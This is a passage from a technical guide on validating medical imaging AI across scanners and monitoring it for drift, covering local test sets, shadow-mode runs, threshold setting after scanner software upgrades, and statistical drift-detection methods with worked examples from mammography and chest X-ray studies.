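| Acquisition software version | 0018,1020 |
| Image processing | Hologic 0019,1062; Siemens 0019,1010; GE 0018,1400 and 0018,7006; Fujifilm 0008,2111 |
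| Dose setting | GE and Siemens 0018,7062; Hologic 0019,1049 |
| Anti-scatter grid | 0019,109C |
| Compression paddle | 0018,11A4 or 0018,7062 |

For CT, the list of header fields should include the reconstruction kernel, slice thickness, tube voltage and contrast phase. Some fields will be empty or wrong, and others are hard to interpret. For example, the Hologic processing field can hold 145 values with no published key. Staff can use such a field without understanding it, because a change in its text shows that something on the machine has changed. Medical physicists can collect the headers during their existing quality control visits.

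The owner should then compare the list with the manufacturer's list of supported equipment before the hospital signs the contract. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), a study in a Swiss screening programme, had to leave out 4,256 examinations from one site because the AI could not process images from that site's machine until September 2023.

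### Assemble a local test set

The test set should resemble the examinations the AI will receive. The simplest way to do this is to take consecutive examinations from every scanner during the most recent period for which the hospital knows the outcomes, leaving out any that the manufacturer used for training.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems on deliberately unrepresentative samples of screening mammograms from three Swedish regions, then applied those thresholds to the target population. A mismatch in the make of the mammography machine had the largest effect. Thresholds set on GE images and applied to Philips images raised the false-positive rate by 63 to 442 percent, depending on the AI. When thresholds set on Philips images were applied to GE images, the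 false-positive rate fell by 39 to 78 percent, but the AI systems also detected 13 to 33 percent fewer cancers.

Less obvious mistakes had large effects too. When the researchers selected healthy women from the early years of the archive and women with cancer from the later years, false positives rose by 87 to 130 percent, mainly because the machines and their software had changed in between. A hospital could easily make this mistake by adding recent cancers to an old set of normal examinations. Leaving out women with the densest breasts, who made up less than 3 percent of those screened, raised false positives by 27 to 35 percent.

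Disease is rare in screening, so a consecutive sample large enough to measure sensitivity may be too large to handle. Schurz and colleagues found that a smaller sample works if the hospital reweights it to correct for the healthy women left out. Their 2017 sample had 867 examinations with cancer and 4,334 without, and after reweighting it gave almost the same results as the full year of about 40,900 examinations.

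To correct for this, the hospital counts each healthy examination in the sample as 40,022 ÷ 4,334, or about 9.2, examinations in the full year. If the AI flags 780 of the 867 cancers and 433 of the 4,334 healthy examinations, the raw flag rate is 1,213 of 5,201, or 23 percent. After weighting, the AI flags 780 + 433 × 9.2, or about 4,780 of 40,900 examinations, which is 12 percent. Without the weighting, the hospital would expect about twice as many flags as it would get.

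The length of follow-up used for the reference standard also affects the results. In the Swedish data, the radiologists appeared to have detected 93 percent of cancers when the researchers counted only those diagnosed within 12 months of the examination, but 54 percent when they counted those diagnosed within 36 months. A short follow-up favours the radiologists because most of the cancers it counts were found through their own recalls. Schurz and colleagues recommend at least three years of follow-up for comparing the AI with a hospital's readers. That conflicts with the need for recent images, so a hospital may need an older set to measure accuracy and a recent one to check the flag rate.

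The precision of a sensitivity estimate also depends on how many patients in the test set have the disease, regardless of how many are healthy. If the AI finds 27 of 30 pneumothoraces, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 97 percent. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval runs from 85 to 93 percent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimate that 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers are needed to measure sensitivity in a subgroup to within five percentage points. Few hospitals will have that many for each scanner. A local test set can therefore show that the AI misses far too much disease on a particular scanner, but it will rarely detect a small loss of sensitivity.

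### Run the AI in shadow mode

A good result on the test set does not show that the installed system works, because stored images skip most of the steps that live ones go through. Shadow mode tests those steps by sending the AI live examinations through the real router and archive. Staff then compare its output with the radiologists' reports.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe a fault of the kind that a shadow run can catch. Their study connected an AI called Mia to the breast screening service of NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland. The AI never received the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of those eligible, because old software ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes without activity. It also declined to read another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its permitted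 uses. Neither figure would have come out of a test on selected images. Radiologists read all these women's mammograms as usual, but a service that had already replaced one of its readers with the AI would have been short of a reader for more than a third of its examinations.

During the shadow run, staff count the eligible examinations and the results, check that each result belongs to the right patient, measure how long results take, and record every score. The run should include weekends, night shifts and each scanner. The chest X-ray tool in the earlier examples receives 250 X-rays a week from two rooms, so a four-week run would provide about 500 X-rays per room if both were equally busy. If one room is quieter, the hospital can keep that room in shadow mode longer.

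Shadow mode cannot show how people will behave once they see the output. Radiologists may dismiss correct flags or trust the AI too much, and the hospital will find this out only after the AI goes live.

### A preset threshold in Scotland

In an earlier, retrospective study of the Grampian service, published in 2023, researchers from the University of Aberdeen, the health service and the AI's manufacturer ran Mia version 2.0.1 on 55,916 stored screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. The results did not affect anyone's care. The later study used version 3, so these figures are for an older version. The service's five mammography machines were all the same Hologic model. The manufacturer had trained Mia on images from Hologic and three other makes of machine, but nobody had evaluated it on this Hologic model.

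Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and its preset threshold was 0.1117. It performed very well by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the preset threshold it flagged 21,929 of the 45,444 women in the test set, or 48.3 percent. The first human reader recalled 5.4 percent of them.

The manufacturer used a separate set of local examinations to choose a new threshold of 0.2938 for the whole site. When the researchers plotted the monthly flag rates at this threshold, the rates jumped at four of the machines, each on a different date. Using the image headers, the researchers traced each jump to an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Although the AI itself had not changed, monthly flag rates were between 8.3 and 13.2 percent on the old software and between 23.8 and 38.6 percent on the new.

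The different dates make this strong evidence, because a rise caused by the women or the season should have appeared at all the machines at once. The human readers gave no warning, because the upgrade did not visibly affect their work. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8 to 6.9 percent before the upgrade and from 2.5 to 7.9 percent after.

The manufacturer eventually set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. Only 66 of the 450 screen-detected cancers came from after the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 additional cancer cases to make the later threshold less sensitive to chance. The table compares the results from these thresholds with those from the preset threshold in the same women.

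| | Preset threshold | Separate thresholds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, of 45,444 | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 16,033 fewer |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 21 fewer |

With the lower flag rate, the AI therefore missed one more cancer for about every 760 women it no longer flagged. How much that matters depends on how the service uses the AI. Human readers had found all 303 of these cancers, so where two people still read every mammogram, the missing flags might change little. If the AI replaced one of the readers, some of the 21 cancers could go undetected.

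The new thresholds may also have caused Mia to miss more interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light between screening rounds. Mia flagged 47 of 138 with the new thresholds. The study does not give the number for the preset threshold, but it can only have been the same or higher. The new rate of 13.0 percent was still more than twice the first reader's.

Later accounts of the study tend to conflate two findings. The 48.3 percent came from applying the preset threshold to the whole test set, and about four-fifths of the study's examinations came from machines that still had the old software. The threefold rise after the upgrade occurred at the single site threshold. In the Royal College of Radiologists' version, which an earlier section followed, the AI flags nearly half of all examinations after the upgrade. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports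 that the rate fell to 13.0 percent and then rose threefold, but the separate thresholds that produced the 13.0 percent were used to correct that rise. Mackenzie and colleagues describe the increase as fourfold and attribute it to a later software version, 1.10.0.412.

Hospitals need to take different precautions for each finding. A preset threshold can be badly wrong from the first day of use, and a threshold that suits the site can suddenly stop working after an upgrade.

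### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when new image processing raises every score equally and pushes more women over the threshold.

A simplified model shows how small the shift can be. Suppose the scores of women without cancer follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of women with cancer follow the same curve around a mean of 2.3. The AUC is then 0.95. With a threshold of 1.28:

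| Change to every score | AUC | Women without cancer flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 10% | 85% |
| Rises by 0.7 | 0.95 | 28% | 96% |
| Falls by 0.7 | 0.95 | 2.4% | 63% |

The rise nearly triples the number of false alarms, much as in Grampian. The fall is more dangerous because the AI missed more than twice as many cancers as before, while readers would probably welcome the drop in false alarms from 10 to 2.4 percent.

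A hospital that relies on AUC may miss the problem even if it mixes old and new images. If half the examinations came from a machine on which the AI's scores were unchanged and half from one on which they had risen by 0.7, the combined AUC would be about 0.94.

In this model, raising or lowering the threshold by 0.7 fully restores performance. This works only because the ranking stayed the same, which does not always happen. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied ultrasound elastography, which measures the stiffness of a breast lump. They trained several small research models on measurements from one version of the ultrasound software, then tested them on 385 patients measured with both that version and its successor. The new software gave much higher readings for the same lumps. The AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872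 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third.

These models used a few measurements and the patient's age, not whole images, and all the machines came from one manufacturer. Still, all three models were trained on the same data, and nobody could have predicted from the release notes which would get worse. A new threshold would not have fixed the third model. A hospital needs patients with confirmed disease in its test set to detect that kind of failure, because the flag rate alone cannot reveal it.

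### Choosing the threshold

The hospital can choose only from the thresholds that the manufacturer permits, but it still needs a rule for choosing. It should write the rule down before looking at the results, because afterwards it could defend almost any threshold.

One approach is to choose the score threshold based on workload. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers used 114,229 local mammograms to find the threshold that would flag the top 10 percent, a share they judged the clinic could manage. This method is easy to explain and requires no diagnoses. But the mammograms dated from 2006 to 2023, and a threshold that flags 10 percent of them may flag a very different share of images from the newest scanner.

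Another way to choose a threshold is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Blum and colleagues did this for ProFound AI, a commercial product that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, using 22,673 Swiss screening examinations from three makes of machine. The best single threshold was 23, which flagged 23.5 percent of examinations from Siemens machines, 22.7 percent from GE and only 5.0 percent from Philips. They then repeated the calculation for each make.

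| Machine | Best threshold | Flagged at 23 | Flagged at its own threshold | Sensitivity at 23 | Sensitivity at its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| All | | 18.6% | 12.7% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

With separate thresholds, the AI flagged almost a third fewer examinations but two more of the 115 screen-detected cancers. The figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations. The Youden index is also a questionable rule for choosing screening thresholds. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and one of specificity, although this programme had about 170 women without cancer for every woman with it.

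Even with a separate threshold for the Philips machine, the AI found only 27 of 35 cancers there, while the two human readers had found 33. An executive of the AI's manufacturer told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference. The sample is small, but the hospital does not have to prove that an AI is unsafe before keeping it off a machine. Blum and colleagues suggest that withdrawing the AI from certain devices may be the right decision.

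With separate thresholds, a radiologist who reads images from all three machines would have to remember that a score of 25 is high for a Philips image but unremarkable for a Siemens one. Hospitals can avoid this by hiding the score and showing only whether the AI flagged the examination.

An alternative is to adjust the scores. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that converts each score from a new scanner into the score with the same rank on a reference scanner. For example, if 13 percent of examinations score above 0.43 on the new scanner and 13 percent score above 0.27 on the reference scanner, 0.43 becomes 0.27. The threshold can then stay the same, and a given score means roughly the same thing on both scanners.

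The method needs no diagnoses, and about 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough in mammography tests. On the scanner with the largest shift, it raised the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.65. It also corrected for a simulated software upgrade that made the images sharper. Several of the researchers worked for Mia's manufacturer, and the tests used a simple research model, not Mia itself.

The method assumes that the AI still ranks patients correctly and that about the same share of patients on each scanner have the disease. If the new scanner is in a clinic for women with symptoms, more of its patients will have cancer and their scores should be higher. Realignment would lower those scores until the flag rate matched that of the screening service, and the AI would miss cancers. Any rule that aims for a fixed flag rate has the same weakness. Realignment also changes the output of a medical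 device, so only the manufacturer can introduce it.

However the hospital chooses the threshold, it should check that threshold on examinations that were not used to choose it. A sample of 500 examinations gives a fair estimate of the flag rate. If the true rate is 13 percent, the rate in the sample will usually be between 10 and 16 percent.

### Old thresholds on new images in London

Kelly and colleagues ran version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI in shadow mode at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023 to 2024. The sites belonged to two screening services, and the researchers had chosen a threshold for each service using its own images from 2016.

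Both thresholds were too low. The AI flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service, where the first reader recalled 3.8 percent, and 12.3 percent at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3 percent. The researchers had planned for this by scheduling a review of the figures after two weeks and setting two targets. The AI should flag no more than two percentage points more women than the first reader recalled, and the predicted number of cases needing a further decision because of disagreement should stay below 2.5 times the usual number.

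They used flag rates because no one yet knew which women would later develop cancer, and at the rates in the study each service would have had fewer than 20 screen-detected cancers by then. After they raised the thresholds, the AI flagged 6.7 percent of women at the first service and 10 percent at the second. The first reader recalled 4.7 percent at both. The target was a gap of no more than two percentage points between the AI and the first reader, so the first service just met it and the second missed it by more than three points.

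Chance is unlikely to explain the second result, because in 3,726 examinations it would normally move a rate of 7 percent by less than one percentage point either way. Kelly and colleagues report that the mix of women varied widely from week to week and that cancer was more common in the later period. Two weeks of data revealed a large error in the threshold but were not enough to correct it in one attempt. A hospital should plan for at least two rounds of adjustment before the AI goes live.

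The AI's ranking had not deteriorated, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the older data and the London run when the researchers measured it the same way. They think newer machines contributed to the shift, along with changes in the women and in the readers, who had become more cautious about recalling women since 2016. In their older data, the AI flagged 6.3 percent of examinations from one Hologic model and 10.9 percent from its successor, which Grampian also used. This AI and Mia come from different companies, so the Scottish result is less likely to be peculiar to Mia.

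The London women's care was not affected while the researchers corrected the thresholds, because no reader saw the AI's output. If the service had gone live with the 2016 thresholds, the AI would have produced about twice as many flags as the service expected, and staff might have learned to ignore them.

### Record a baseline for each scanner

When the AI passes, the owner records its performance on each scanner separately, so that later checks can compare new results with this record. A department-wide average could stay the same while the AI flagged too many scans from one machine and too few from another.

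The table gives an invented baseline for the pneumothorax AI in the emergency department's two X-ray rooms. It assumes that the X-rays are consecutive and all have confirmed diagnoses.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and software | Model L, 4.2 | Model M, 2.0 |
| Processing setting | Chest standard | Chest high contrast |
| AI version and threshold | 3.2.1, 0.5 | 3.2.1, 0.5 |
| X-rays in the test | 1,000 | 400 |
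| Eligible X-rays with a result in the shadow run | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Median score | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Flag rate | 13.5% (135) | 14.3% (57) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 90 of 100 (83 to 94%) | 35 of 40 (74 to 95%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 855 of 900 (93 to 96%) | 338 of 360 (91 to 96%) |

The true sensitivity in room 2 could be as low as 74 percent, even though the two rooms' results look similar and the flag rates give no reason for concern. The hospital could collect more pneumothorax cases from that room before going live, or go live and review every missed case there until it has 100 pneumothorax cases. It should not combine the two rooms to get a narrower interval, because the test was meant to find out whether they differ.

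The record should include the individual scores as well as the summary figures. If the flag rate changes later, investigators can see whether all the scores moved or only those of a few patients. The owner should also keep a copy of the test images exactly as the AI received them. Rerunning the AI on these images shows whether the software has changed, but it cannot detect a later change in the scanner because the images were taken before it.

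Many hospitals will struggle to do all this. The researchers in Grampian thought that many centres would lack the data or expertise to set their own thresholds, and proposed a national framework for breast screening with representative images from across the country. This would help hospitals assess sensitivity, for which local numbers are too small. Hospitals would still need to check the flag rate locally, because the British audit found combinations of settings that a national collection might well not contain.

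### Repeat the checks after a scanner change

The baseline applies to the scanner as it was on that day. During the later study in Grampian, De Vries and colleagues therefore paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines. But the machines had received another software version before the study began, and the manufacturer recommended setting the thresholds again. The team could not do this in the time available and under its governance rules, so it used thresholds based on the older local images. Mia flagged 14.6 percent of women, compared with 13.0 percent in the retrospective study.

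With 10,889 women, that difference is too large to be sampling error alone. The paper mentions the software version and natural variation in recall rates as possible causes, and the newer version of the AI could also have contributed. An increase of this size did little harm. The main lesson is that even a team that knew about the risk could not complete the recheck in time, so hospitals should put the recheck into the project plan for the scanner upgrade and agree on the date with the AI's manufacturer in advance.

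Some scanner changes need more validation effort than others. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined how seven acquisition settings related to the accuracy of 11 research models, individually and combined, on 28,278 mammograms. Differences in the settings were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in specificity. Each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure reduced the combined AI's specificity by 4.5 points but had no clear effect on radiologists. Stronger compression slightly reduced radiologists' specificity but had no detectable effect on the AI.

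These are associations in routine data, and women who need a higher exposure may differ in other ways. Still, the associations suggest that radiologists are poor judges of which changes will affect an AI's performance. Kelly and colleagues found broadly consistent performance across Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, although a change of manufacturer might have seemed a greater threat. However, two Hologic models gave clearly different flag rates. The make of a scanner is therefore too crude a guide, and any change in the model, software version or settings should trigger a recheck.

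A reasonable minimum would be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New scanner or detector | Check that the manufacturer supports it, then repeat the whole procedure for that machine |
| New version of the image processing or reconstruction software | Shadow run, flag rate and scores against the baseline, threshold, and a sample of patients with confirmed disease |
| New dose setting, protocol, kernel or slice thickness | Flag rate and scores; patients with confirmed disease if either has moved |
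| New station name, study description or archive software | Count of eligible examinations and results |

CT needs particular attention because staff can change a reconstruction from the console without an engineer's visit. A change can also affect whether the AI runs at all, as it did with the photon-counting scanners at the Mayo Clinic.

On the day of the change, the hospital puts the AI back into shadow mode for that machine only. If the AI normally flags 13.5 percent of X-rays in room 1, there is a less than 1 percent chance that it will flag fewer than 5 or more than 23 of the next 100 if nothing has changed. After an upgrade like the one in Grampian, it would flag about 40. The room takes 125 X-rays a week, so the hospital would detect a shift that large within a week. Detecting a smaller shift takes about 500 X-rays, or a month. A busy screening site can collect 500 examinations in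 a few days, according to Roschewitz and colleagues.

A normal flag rate after 500 examinations is good evidence that the threshold still fits, provided the patient mix has not changed. It gives little evidence about ranking, as the third ultrasound model showed. The hospital should therefore individually review the first patients scanned on the changed machine who have confirmed disease, even after the AI is back in use.

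Where possible, staff should compare the AI's results on the same examinations processed with the old and new software, so that differences between patients don't affect the comparison. Mammography machines first produce an unprocessed image and then the version that radiologists see, but few hospitals keep the unprocessed one. If a hospital saves a few hundred unprocessed images before an upgrade, and the scanner's vendor can process them with the new software, the hospital can run the AI on both versions and count how many results change.

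Mackenzie and colleagues warn that engineers cannot always reverse a scanner upgrade. A department with several scanners should therefore upgrade one first and wait for the results of the AI recheck before upgrading the others. The AI can continue to work on the other scanners in the meantime, and if it turns out to be incompatible with the new software, the hospital will have to read scans without AI from only one machine.

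## Detecting drift before diagnoses are known

Once the AI is in clinical use, the hospital can compare new examinations with each scanner's baseline immediately, but it usually has to wait longer to compare the AI's answers with diagnoses. Pathology results take days or weeks, and a screening programme may learn only years later which cancers it missed. In the meantime, staff can monitor the header fields, the image features, the AI's scores and the flag rate. None of these measures accuracy, but a change in any of them can mean the AI is no longer working under the conditions in which the hospital tested it.

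### Header fields

The simplest check looks for new values in the image header and requires no statistics. For each machine, monitoring software stores every value that appeared in a header field during the baseline period and sends an alert when an image arrives with a different one. An alert on the software version field would have revealed the Scottish mammography upgrades on the first image from each machine after its upgrade. The method suits fields with a limited set of values, such as the detector model or processing setting. It misses any change that the vendor does not record in the header.

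Existing values can also become more or less common. The chi-squared test compares the number of examinations with each value to the number that the baseline predicts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Suppose 20 percent of the chest X-rays in the baseline are front-to-back views, which staff often take when a patient is too ill to stand. In a week with 250 X-rays, the hospital expects 50 of these views and 200 others. If it gets 75 and 175, χ² = 25² ÷ 50 + 25² ÷ 200 = 15.6. With two categories, χ² exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5 percent of the time, so the mix of views has almost certainly changed. The formula fails for a value that never appeared in the baseline, because its expected count is zero, so the hospital needs the new-value alert as well.

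A change in the mix of X-ray views can affect an AI's performance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) tracked 17 fields from the image headers and the radiology information system for chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital. In 2020, the share of front-to-back views rose from less than 20 percent to more than 40 percent. These views make the heart look larger, and the AI's AUC for detecting an enlarged heart fell at about the same time. The patients also changed that year because of COVID-19, so the views may not explain the whole fall.

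### AI scores

The AI's scores can reveal changes that no header field records. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test compares two sets of scores. For each score s, F(s) is the share of examinations that score s or lower, and the test finds the largest gap between the baseline and the new examinations:

D = max |F_baseline(s) − F_new(s)|

If nothing has changed, D exceeds the following limit about 5 percent of the time, where n and m are the numbers of examinations in the two sets:

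limit ≈ 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

With 1,000 baseline examinations and 60 new ones, the limit is 0.18. With 240 new ones, it is 0.10.

The K-S test uses all the scores, so it can detect a shift that has a smaller effect on the flag rate. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, raising every score by 0.7 increased the share of healthy women flagged by 18 percentage points, from 10 to 28 percent. The largest gap between the two score curves is 27 points, at a score well below the threshold.

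The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how large a difference is. Staff sort the scores into bands and calculate the share of examinations in each band for the baseline (pᵢ) and the new period (qᵢ). With mᵢ as the average of the two shares:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no band in common. With only two bands, flagged and unflagged, a rise in the flag rate from 13 to 30 percent gives a divergence of only 0.03, even though the rate has more than doubled. With ten bands, a week of 60 examinations would average about 0.03 even if nothing had changed. The divergence is therefore useful only when compared with earlier weeks that used the same bands and had similar numbers of examinations.

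*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weekly chart for one scanner. The divergence crossed its limit in week 7, after a software update in week 6. Staff paused the triage AI, corrected errors in the image preparation and retested the AI. The divergence was back to normal in week 10.

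### A flag-rate chart for each scanner

The flag rate contains less information than the full set of scores, but clinicians understand it easily and it translates directly into workload. A control chart shows whether each week's rate is within the range that chance normally produces. For a baseline rate p and n examinations a week, the usual limits are three standard deviations, or three sigma, from the baseline:

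limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a department has four scanners, each with 60 examinations a week and a baseline flag rate of 13 percent. After a software upgrade, the rate on one scanner rises to 30 percent. The department's overall rate is then (3 × 13 + 30) ÷ 4, or about 17 percent.

| | All four scanners together | The upgraded scanner alone |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations a week | 240 | 60 |
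| Upper limit | 19.5% | 26.0% |
| Expected rate after the upgrade | 17.25% | 30% |
| Chance of crossing the limit in any one week | 19% | 76% |

In a typical week, the upgraded scanner's own rate crosses its limit, but the pooled rate stays under its limit. Because weekly counts vary, the pooled chart would eventually raise an alarm too, but only after about five weeks on average, while the scanner's own chart would usually raise one in the first or second week. If nothing changes, the four separate charts together will give a false alarm at an upper limit only about once every 17 months.

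The weekly chart is much worse at detecting a fall in the flag rate, which can mean that the AI is missing disease. For 60 examinations, the lower limit is just below zero, so even a week with no flags would not cross it. The hospital can add a rule to investigate any week with no flags, which would happen by chance in only about 1 scanner-week in 4,000. For smaller falls, it can combine four weeks of examinations from the same scanner. The lower limit is then 6.5 percent, and if the true rate has dropped to 5 percent, the chart has about an 85 percent chance of showing it. The hospital can also use CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time.

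The limits also depend on how accurate the baseline is. A baseline from 500 examinations can easily be three percentage points too high or too low, which would put the weekly upper limit anywhere from 22 to 30 percent. Staff should therefore recalculate the baseline after the first few months, provided they have no reason to think anything changed during that time.

### Image features and tests on model outputs

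New image processing can change the pixels without adding a new header value. Comparing every pixel is impractical, so a neural network first reduces each image to a list of several hundred numbers, known as features. Similar images get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the lists from two periods:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

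The function k measures the similarity between two images and is usually calculated as exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²), where x and y are their feature lists and σ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. Identical images have a similarity of 1. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among the old images and 0.6 among the new ones. MMD² is then zero if the average similarity between old and new images is also 0.6, and 0.2 if that average is 0.5.

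To test whether chance could explain the difference, the software pools the two sets, then splits them at random and recalculates MMD, perhaps 999 times. If 9 of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.01.

The same test works on the AI's outputs. If an AI gives a separate score for each of 14 findings, those 14 scores replace the image features. This is called black box shift detection because the hospital can do it using only the outputs, without access to the model.

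*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection using image features, the AI's outputs, and both combined on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. During the first wave of COVID-19, the AI's average AUC stayed roughly stable, but the combined test detected the change in the X-rays, though with a delay.

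The stable AUC does not prove that the AI was unaffected. It was an average over many findings, so a gain on one could have hidden a loss on another. When Kore and colleagues simulated changes, the results for individual findings moved more than the averages did. They also used software to extract their reference answers from radiology reports, and that software could have become less accurate when the reports began to describe a new disease.

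Detection depended heavily on the number of images. The researchers compared two sets of X-rays and replaced part of one set, which already included some men, with X-rays of men only. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000, the test detected the change once they had replaced 40 percent of the set. The emergency department in the earlier examples, with 250 chest X-rays a week, would need 16 weeks to collect 4,000.

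Detection also depended on which patients were added. With 4,000 images, the combined test detected a 5 percent addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an addition of patients over 65 only at 30 percent. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

A hospital could detect a rise in its share of male patients from the sex recorded in image headers, without using image features. If half the patients in the baseline were men and 40 percent of the set were replaced with men, the share of men would rise to 70 percent. A chi-squared test on 500 headers would then give a value of 80, far above the 5 percent significance threshold of 3.84. Feature tests are more useful for changes that the headers do not record.

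### Counting the false alarms

A hospital that adopts all these methods can easily have 20 measures for one AI. If it tests each one weekly at the 5 percent level, it should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week when nothing has changed. If the measures are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, of weeks. Running the 20 tests separately on each of four scanners will produce about four false alarms a week. Under the monitoring plan in an earlier section, the AI's owner has 15 minutes a week for routine checks, which is not enough to investigate an alarm every week.

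In practice, measures are rarely independent. For example, patient age and the proportion of urgent examinations may change together. This correlation does not change the average number of false alarms, but it tends to make them occur in clusters, which can look like convincing evidence of a real problem.

One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Each of the 20 measures then has a 0.25 percent chance of a false alarm, and the hospital gets about one every 20 weeks. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. For a K-S test with 1,000 baseline examinations and 60 new ones, the limit rises from 0.18 to 0.24. Alternatively, the hospital can keep the 5 percent level but act only when the same measure raises an alarm two weeks in a row. This also gives about one false alarm every 20 weeks, but it delays the response to a real change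 by a week.

Busy hospitals have the opposite problem, which neither remedy solves. With 10,000 examinations in each set, the K-S test raises an alarm for a gap of only 0.02, which may not matter in practice. In the Massachusetts data, Merkow and colleagues found that p-values repeatedly crossed the alarm level when no substantial shift had occurred, even with a Bonferroni correction. A hospital should therefore also decide how large a change must be to warrant investigation.

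### CheXstray and its successor

Another way to reduce the number of alarms is to combine the measures into one score. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, did this for chest X-rays. Each day, their system compares the previous 30 days of examinations with a reference period. It uses K-S tests for continuous quantities such as age, image features and AI scores, and chi-squared tests for categories such as sex and view. It then combines the results:

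combined score = Σ αᵢ × (ψᵢ − ζᵢ) ÷ ηᵢ

In this formula, ψᵢ is the result of one test, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its average and standard deviation in the reference period. Dividing by ηᵢ puts all the tests on the same scale. The weight αᵢ is larger for measures that moved together with the AI's AUC in a set of examinations with known answers. Soin and colleagues chose the sign of the score so that it falls when the data drift.

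They tested the system on archived X-rays from a Spanish hospital by adding unsuitable images. When they mixed side views into a stream of the frontal views that the AI was designed for, its AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the combined score fell to about −4. With only side views, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. In another test, they added three X-rays of children for every original X-ray. The score fell sharply, although the AUC fell much less. A hospital would still want that alarm if its AI was authorised only for adults.

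These changes were large and artificial. The successor, MMC+, had a harder test on 90,581 consecutive chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. Merkow and colleagues replaced the K-S and chi-squared tests with distances that measure the size of a change. For categories they used the Hellinger distance, which still works when a new value appears:

H = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

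For continuous quantities, they used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the old values would have to move to match the new ones. If every AI score rises by 0.05, the Wasserstein distance is 0.05. They also replaced an image-feature network, which needed training on similar X-rays, with a general medical network that hospitals can use without retraining.

In MMC+, a higher score means more drift, and a score of 10 or more raises an alarm. Merkow and colleagues set this limit before looking at any drift, using Cantelli's inequality, which applies to any distribution. To keep the false-alarm rate for each 30-day window at or below p, the limit must be √((1 − p) ÷ p) standard deviations, which is 9.95 for p = 1 percent. If the scores followed a bell curve, 2.3 standard deviations would be enough. The higher limit protects against false alarms but makes detection slower.

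The score rose steeply in mid-March 2020 and stayed high. It caused no false alarms before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, but it did not reach 10 until 27 days after the declaration. Each window covered 30 days, so for the first few weeks the windows still contained many X-rays from before the pandemic. A 15-day window would respond faster but give noisier results.

The relation to accuracy was uneven. The table shows how often the AUC stayed within its normal range, which the researchers defined as within three standard deviations of the reference average.

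| Finding | AUC in normal range, score below 10 | AUC in normal range, score 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 100% | 89% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

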